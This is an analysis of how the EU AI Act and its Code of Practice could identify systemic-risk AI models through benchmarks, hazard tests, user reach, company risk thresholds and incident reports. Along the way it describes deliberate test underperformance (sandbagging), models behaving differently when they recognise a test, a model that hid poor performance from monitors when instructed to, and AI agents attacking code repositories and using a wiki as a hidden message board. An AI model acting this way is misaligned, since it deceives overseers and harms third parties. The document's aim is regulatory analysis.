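The AI Act relies on more than training compute, since Article 51 also mentions "indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the article names no particular one. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the current text, the Commission must add to these indicators and benchmarks by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary.

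Three of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 suggest that the Commission could measure a model's general capability, its specific hazards or the number of people who use it. The centre is the Commission's science service, and its 15 outside experts worked closely with the AI Office. But the proposals have no legal force, and each study carries a notice that it does not state the Commission's position.

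### One score for general capability

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score. The regulator would choose varied benchmarks, test a wide range of models on them and calculate a weight for each benchmark. It would then compare each new model with a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to have high-impact capabilities.

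The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. In their trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounted for 69% of the variation in results. The formula is:

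score = sum over all benchmarks of w × (x − m) / s

For each benchmark, x is the model's result, m is the average result of all the models, s measures how widely their results vary, and w is the weight from the analysis. With the trial's numbers, this becomes:

score = 2.60 × a + 3.27 × b + 2.30 × c + 1.98 × d − 5.25

Here a is the model's result on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), b on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), c on MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and d on HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each result is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, and its score works out as:

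1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

The study gives 0.99 because it used unrounded weights. A model that scored at least 0.99 would therefore have high-impact capabilities.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
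| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

The compute threshold gives the opposite result for two of these models, since it covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. This is a good argument for measuring capability directly.

The trial was rough. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, was recorded as solving 73% of the MATH level 5 problems, against 48% for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and acknowledge the problem with DeepSeek-R1. The ranking stayed much the same when they removed any one benchmark, but that does not show that the underlying results were correct.

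The four benchmarks had almost equal weights, so a plain average would work nearly as well. The study offers one as a simpler alternative that more people would understand.

### Tiered tests, updates and deliberate underperformance

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would start with the cheapest tests. Using illustrative cut-offs, they would stop testing any model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro and give the rest GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that passed this stage would take the remaining tests, which include repairing real software in SWE-bench Verified and building machine-learning systems in MLE-bench.

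Every six months, the regulator would replace outdated benchmarks and revise the threshold and testing instructions. If each revision needed a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, which is half the time between revisions.

A provider could try to avoid the extra duties by training its model to fail the tests or by testing it with poor tools, which researchers call sandbagging. The study proposes banning providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and relying on statistical checks and whistleblowers to expose cheating. The regulator would also prescribe the test settings and could keep some questions secret. If the regulator got a much higher score than the provider with the same methods, the regulator's score would count.

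Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage sandbagging too, since a low score makes a model look weak to customers. This argument is weaker now that leading companies have stopped publishing results for many older tests, because few customers would notice a poor score on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores for MMLU or MATH-500, which are similar to two tests in the trial. Hobbhahn and colleagues' assumption that providers run most of these tests anyway is also out of date.

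### When benchmarks stop working

Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score. GPQA Diamond shows that this rule may keep a benchmark in use too long. GPT-4o scored 44% on it in the trial. By 1 September 2026 the top three models scored between 94.7% and 95.45%, and the testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because it is saturated. The one-point rule would still keep it in use unless the regulator decided that faulty questions made 100% unattainable.

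Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a more flexible definition. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level observed and too close together to separate statistically. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation, and it was more common in older ones. Keeping the questions private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Private questions might therefore prevent cheating without making a benchmark last longer.

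Saturation matters when the regulator compares a model with one of today's leading models, but not when the reference is GPT-4o, whose results are far below the maximum. A model that got 95% on all four tests would score 4.39, and a perfect one 4.90. The best models' scores would all fall within that last half point, so a few faulty questions could decide which of them had the extra duties.

Models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%), including some tests that rejected correct answers.

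*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best models passed 96–97% of SWE-bench Verified by July 2026. On the full set of tasks, that includes at least 60 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Memorised answers are a likely explanation, although the scores alone cannot prove it.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A regulator that followed expert advice and updated its tests on schedule could have replaced one flawed benchmark with another.

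Using many more benchmarks would make each one less important. The research group Epoch AI already combines 59 benchmarks into a score that covers 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. A regulator could probably do the same, but it would still need a steady supply of new, harder tests.

Another option is to look at how models solve the easy tasks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of records of correctly solved tasks. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks, with about one-fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. However, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method was least reliable after a large change in models, when a regulator would most need it.

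### A threshold that rises with the best models

Because the AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, the reference model has to change over time. GPT-4o was an arbitrary choice based on the state of the field in February 2025. By July, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic, and newer models have since far surpassed both.

In the trial, nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. If the regulator had used o1-preview as the reference instead, the threshold would have risen from 0.99 to 2.79, and seven of the nine would have fallen below it despite being just as able to do harm. One of the seven is DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download.

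A relative threshold is defensible because it directs a small regulator's attention to the newest models, whose abilities people understand least. Defenders have also had time to prepare for what older models can do, and an old model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

This argument assumes that defenders will have used the time to improve their security, and they may not have. GPT-6.2 Astra can already take over a well-protected simulated network. If the best models of 2028 are far more capable, an open-weight model with Astra's present skill might no longer legally count as having high-impact capabilities. But a hospital with unpatched computers would be no safer from it. The danger could even be greater than now, because the model would be cheaper to use and anyone could remove its safeguards.

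An absolute threshold would be a fixed level of ability, such as completing a specified network attack without help. Regulators would still have to revise it, since better defences can make an ability less dangerous, but they would not have to raise it each time a competitor released a stronger model. However, more models would cross it every year, including those of small companies, and regulators would have to supervise them all. The Commission also cannot simply replace the current definition with an absolute threshold, because the comparison with the most advanced models is part of the Act.

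### Testing for specific hazards

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding a second trigger based on tests for particular harms. A high general score does not mean a model is dangerous in every respect. If a developer left virology out of the training data, a leading model could excel at mathematics and law but be of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen. A weaker model can also be dangerous. For example, one that never learned to refuse could guide a novice through a cyberattack that a stronger model would not help with.

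Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as conversations with simulated users. Models above a set capability level would then undergo more demanding tests for hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also undergo these more demanding tests, whatever their capability.

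This order saves money but partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. A weak chatbot that helps hackers could fall below the capability level, pass the quick checks and never take the cyber test. A cheap test for each major hazard at the first stage would reduce this problem.

Vanschoren would base classification on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, but does not say whether a model would need both. If both were required, a very capable model that refused every dangerous request would be exempt from the extra duties, contrary to the Commission's view that safeguards do not remove a model from the class. If either were enough, hazard tests could identify dangerous models that a capability score misses. This would be more useful for preventing catastrophes, but the Commission would still have to justify classifying a less capable model under the Act's definition.

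Hazard tests are less developed than capability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets and notes that many cover only narrow problems or contain unreliable questions written by AI models. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a manipulation test, one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. The example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which does not show whether a model would resist correction.

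Many safety tests measure refusals. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tries to get dangerous answers across 12 types of hazard with public and secret prompts, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A low failure rate is useful evidence about what customers will get from a closed model. It is much less useful for an open-weight model because users can train the refusals away, so the regulator would need to test a copy with the refusals removed.

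### Tools, effort and models that recognise tests

Test results also depend on the tools, time and instructions that testers give a model. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give agents only basic tools: a command line, Python and a way to edit files. This is reasonable for comparing models, provided they all benefit about equally from better tools. But a hazard test has to show what determined attackers could achieve with the best tools they can get.

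A model that succeeds at an attack 2% of the time looks harmless in a single trial, but over 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A hazard threshold therefore means little unless it specifies the tools and the number of attempts. The AI Act Service Desk points out that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it.

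The measures against sandbagging assume that a company is holding its model back. A model could also underperform on its own if it detects signs that it is being tested. The regulator would then get the same low result as the provider, even if both had followed the instructions honestly. In hazard tests, such signs can also make a model behave better than it would in use. Vanschoren recommends red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitoring after release. Monitoring would reveal some of what the tests missed, but only once people were already using the model.

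### Counting users

Counting users avoids the problems with test questions. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by asking a chatbot a question. This excludes people who only read an article written with the chatbot.

Each month, companies that offer access to a model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a minimum number of requests. Services without registration would count IP addresses instead. Companies would also report the number of accounts used to connect other software to the model. Because one such account could serve an app with a million users, the app's operator would report its users too. The regulator would add up the figures for each model, accepting some double counting.

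Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies with thousands of users should report, and that reach should count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. They reject surveys as an alternative because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

The Act already contains a much lower figure in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left this unchanged. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no figure for them.

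Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission must still consider the other criteria and make a decision. It is unclear how far reach alone could justify that decision, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* treats reach as an alternative to high capability, whereas the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities.

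Reach matters most for small harms that add up. Suppose a chatbot's political bias changes the vote of one user in a thousand. With 10,000 users, this affects ten votes, which would hardly ever change the result. With 50 million users, it affects 50,000, enough to decide a close election. The model doesn't have to be especially capable, and nobody has to misuse it. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already.

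A catastrophic attack may need only one user. A model with 200 users could help a terrorist group make a weapon, and the unreleased research model that drove most of July's attack on Hugging Face had no customers. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model on their own computers, because there are too few to affect a count in the millions, but these users may matter most for misuse of open-weight models.

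Reach still affects catastrophic risk to some extent, because more users means more people who might attempt an attack. But a low user count is no evidence that a model is safe, so a regulator concerned with catastrophes could use reach to decide which dangerous models to examine first, but not to ignore any of them.

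## Risk limits that developers set under the Code of Practice

Compute, test scores and user numbers can help identify which models need closer scrutiny, but not how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, the company that develops a model makes that decision first. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out the steps in detail but lets the company choose most of the values for its risk limits.

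### One model's route through the Code

A company that has signed the Code and is training a new frontier model needs a framework, a document that explains how the company assesses systemic risks and which ones it accepts. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires the company to approve this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

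During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it must complete a full assessment.

The company starts by identifying the risks. It must include the four that the Code specifies and search for others, such as risks to elections or the power supply. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a small group uses the model to make a known pathogen.

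The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model and working out how the model's abilities could lead to harm. It must estimate both the probability and severity of the harm, but it can do so in words. One of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

Next, the company places the model in a risk tier and applies its acceptance criteria. In biology, a low tier might cover models that can explain published methods, and a higher tier might cover models that can guide a novice through laboratory work. The company's framework describes the safeguards that each tier requires. Once those are in place, the company can find the risk acceptable and release the model, even if it is in a higher tier.

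The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some abilities, the model may improve later and users may bypass the safeguards. If it suspects that its tests understate the model's abilities by a whole tier, it could apply the next tier's safeguards early.

The company can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to further development and to the company's own use of the model.

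| Item | Who decides | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | The Code names four; the company identifies others | A structured search |
| Risk estimate | The company | Probability and severity, in words or numbers |
| Tiers | The company | Measurable, based on capability, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| Acceptance criteria | The company | A description and a justification |
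| Safety margin | The company | "Appropriate" for the risk |
| Whether to proceed | The company | Only if it finds the risks acceptable |

### What the AI Office receives

By the time of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

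The Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends its main reasons for releasing the model without delay. A company that released models as often as Google did this autumn could release its next one before officials had finished studying the last report.

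The framework may give the Office earlier warning, because it must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The company must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month.

Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, do not have to set risk tiers or write a Model Report in the form the Code sets out, but they still have to show that their own methods meet the Act's requirements. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information than signatories do.

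### From tolerable harm to a capability limit

A company that considers a model too dangerous if it can guide a novice through making a virus needs a reason to draw the line there and not at a weaker ability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose first deciding how much harm is tolerable. Researchers then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to that harm, and use it to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold.

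Other industries already have limits on risk. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Engineers can estimate such risks partly from long records of how components fail, but no comparable record exists for frontier AI.

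The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. The formula for one kind of biological attack is:

expected yearly deaths = people attempting × chance of success with the model × deaths per success

Suppose a regulator tolerates at most 100 expected deaths a year, 20 people attempt the attack each year, and each success kills 1,000 people. The highest tolerable chance of success per attempt is then 100 / (20 × 1,000), or 0.5%.

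As in the earlier example of a three-step plan, a novice without AI has a 10% chance of completing each step and so a 0.1% chance of completing all three, which gives 20 expected deaths a year. If a model raised the chance at one step to 50%, the overall chance would be exactly 0.5%. A model therefore reaches the capability limit when it lets novices complete one of the steps half the time, which a company could test in a laboratory trial.

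Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, so the figure of 20 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| People attempting each year | Expected deaths at a 0.5% chance of success | Highest tolerable chance | What a model could do at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5% | Make one step certain and raise another to 50% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.5% | Raise one step to 50% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.05% | Nothing, because the risk without AI is already too high |

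With 200 attackers, there would be 200 expected deaths a year before anyone used a model. The regulator could exclude these deaths by limiting only the deaths that the model adds. Under a limit of 100 added deaths a year, a model could raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at one step from 10% to at most 15%.

An error in the number of deaths per attack would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the inputs. The inputs can also affect one another, since an easier attack might tempt more people to try. The Code does not specify whether a company that is unsure of one input by a factor of ten should leave a tenfold safety margin or look for better evidence.

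Because of such uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the latter. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk when it wants to release a model. It also helps the company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. But it gives the company a reason to underestimate risk. In the example, the company could make a dangerous model look acceptable by assuming two attackers instead of 20.

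### How three companies' thresholds compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No threshold in this policy | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
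| Biology | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the process without people | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
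| Automated AI research | Could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the rate of progress | High: is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates the research | Lower: has substantially accelerated AI progress. Higher: can fully automate any team's work at a similar cost |

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. The company covers cyberattacks in a separate framework that it published in December 2025 for California's law.

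OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's legal duties under the Code and California's law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition is much narrower than the AI Act's, which has no minimum number of deaths and also covers harm to fundamental rights.

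The companies measure the extra help a model gives against a fixed baseline in the past. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher biology threshold gives the best models of 2023 as an example. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools available in 2021. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, many small increases could add up to a large danger without any model crossing a threshold.

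Most of the wording in these limits is vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. With the example's 20 attackers and 1,000 deaths per successful attack, expected deaths would be 2 a year at 0.01% and 20,000 a year at 100%.

No major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that companies would accept. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code and found mostly qualitative indicators, with no link to particular tests or numbers. xAI's 2025 framework did set a numerical limit, under which a model must answer fewer than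 one in 20 restricted queries, but this measures refusals rather than harm.

The 2026 policies still do not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level" and acknowledges that its assessments are partly subjective. OpenAI sets a severity threshold of 50 deaths but no limit on the likelihood of such an event. The Code requires measurable tiers, but a company can meet that requirement with a test score and express the risk itself in words.

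### OpenAI's release of a "Critical" model

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described "Critical" as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI was then preparing for new models to reach "High", the level below. On a hacking exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later.

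The release was consistent with OpenAI's general rule of withholding very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in 2025 the company had not yet worked out what it would do at the Critical level. It therefore probably chose some of the safeguards when it already had a valuable model nearly ready to sell. Choosing them earlier would have been better, since a company has less reason to choose weak safeguards before it has a product to release.

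OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections that include stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also found that, when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. This finding is more worrying for any limit that depends on tests, because a model that did this on its own could end up in too low a tier. OpenAI found the problem mainly under such instructions, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

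The UK institute's network test supports the Critical rating, but it was run with the safeguards off, so it could not show whether they are good enough. The Code requires developers to set a tier that the model has not reached. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI needs at least one higher cyber tier for models like Astra.

### Anthropic's two judgements in November 2026

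In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its higher biology threshold. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, according to the safety report published with that model (its system card).

The higher threshold is difficult to test because it concerns weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19, and a well-funded team that, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A laboratory trial with novices shows little about what such a team could do, and nobody could safely try out the whole process. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

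Anthropic had revised this threshold six months earlier, in May, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). There is no sign that it made the change to let Mythos 5.2 pass, and the new wording may well be better. But the revision shows that a company can change its own limit between one model and the next.

By contrast, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and AI assistance is a plausible cause. For example, if a normal year's improvements were equivalent to multiplying training compute by nine, improvements in a year at double the rate would be equivalent to multiplying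 it by about 81.

In February, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that the model had reached it. Five days before the November filing, METR published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research applies only once AI has accelerated progress, although the company also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a capability level may be near. Evidence of what has happened is easier to check than a forecast, but a company that waits for that evidence may already have much stronger models by the time it strengthens its safeguards. Anthropic's rule, which relies on a forecast, is better for a danger that could grow this quickly, provided that outsiders can examine the forecast.

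Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to develop much stronger security, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on such models if it has removed important information from the public version. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, which would require a strong case that models would not make even state-backed users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic's own promises to meet that standard depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead of them, it commits to delaying its models as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also made commitments aimed at following the standard when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

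### Should companies set their own limits?

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the companies that profit from a release choose the limits and can later relax them. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. In February 2026, it dropped its general promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

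Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account, because releasing its own model would add little risk if theirs were equally capable and had few safeguards. Each argument makes some sense for a single company, but if all companies reason this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should probably judge the safety of all frontier developers.

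Some of Anthropic's commitments do not depend on what its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company still commits to a minimum set of protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, including access controls and automated filters for dangerous requests.

The Code limits how far companies can justify a risk by citing their competitors. It exempts a model from the security requirements if a more capable one is freely downloadable, but has no general exception for risks that other companies already create. A signatory that argued its competitors already create the same risk would still have to explain to the AI Office why the resulting risk was acceptable.

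Defenders of self-set limits argue that only developers know enough to set them, because developers can study unreleased models and see how training changes them, while officials may have only a report. This is a good reason for companies to propose capability thresholds, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how many deaths are tolerable, which is not a technical question. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, though they want companies to start experimenting with such thresholds now.

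A second reply is that the Code makes companies commit in advance and justify their choices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that criteria set beforehand prevent a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. This protection is only partial, because a company can still weaken a limit by updating its framework. But it has to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

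The AI Office can also contest a signatory's limit. Because the law sets no maximum level of risk, officials have to show that the company's reasoning is inadequate, which takes time and expertise that the Office's small evaluation unit may not have. They could still ask a company why it assumed two attackers rather than 20, or why it left no margin for error.

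## Incidents, expert warnings and declared emergencies as triggers

A trigger based on an actual attack doesn't depend on risk limits that a developer can weaken by rewriting its own framework. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and it lets a panel of outside experts warn the AI Office about a model. Other EU laws cover cyber crises, epidemics and disasters of any cause. All of these can prompt officials to act without a test score or a compute figure, but most do so late.

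### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no deadline in days, but the final Code of Practice sets a different one for each type of harm (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

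| Harm | In the Act's own definition? | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes | 15 days |

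A company has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because officials can do more with an early report when an attack on a network may still be spreading.

The time to report runs from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be long after the harm. Reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough, even without proof. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, but a full analysis of the causes can wait. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

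The definition covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". If a criminal used a model to write malware that shut down a hospital and a patient died, the model would have contributed indirectly to the death. Harm to infrastructure, however, counts only if it is "irreversible". A week-long power cut might not count, because engineers can fully repair the damage, but a death during it would.

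The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident for high-risk AI systems. The draft expressly excludes incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models, so their providers have less help in deciding whether an incident is serious enough to qualify.

### The May and July incidents

The attack on the code repository RubyGems in May 2026 does not fit the Act's definition well. It caused no known injuries, and the disruption was reversible, since RubyGems reopened sign-ups after four days. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agents succeeded in stealing users' access keys. If they did, the theft might have led to a breach of data-protection law. The attack fits the Code's five-day category much better because that category includes cyberattacks.

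On 18 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the attack by then and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both treat the report as one that the AI Act required, though Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report. The Commission's confirmation is not a formal finding that OpenAI broke the law.

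OpenAI says it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to steal keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later. If they are right, OpenAI should have reported the attack under the Code it signed, even if nobody can show that it worked. The company could still argue that the Code goes further than the Act and that the legal duty covers only the Act's list of harms.

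The deadline depends on when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. The researchers published their findings on 11 September. If the company did not know before then, the five-day deadline fell on 16 September, two days before Euractiv published its article.

OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. On 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents, so under the Code the first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the break-in had ended. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that an unreleased research model caused most of the damage, while many of the Act's duties concern models on the market. Recital 115 of the Act supports a wider reading, since it refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the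 model".

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI told the Commission that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and PYMNTS both cite Reuters as saying that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the incident but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both versions seem to come from the same Commission remarks, in which a spokesperson warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". One of the outlets may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant.

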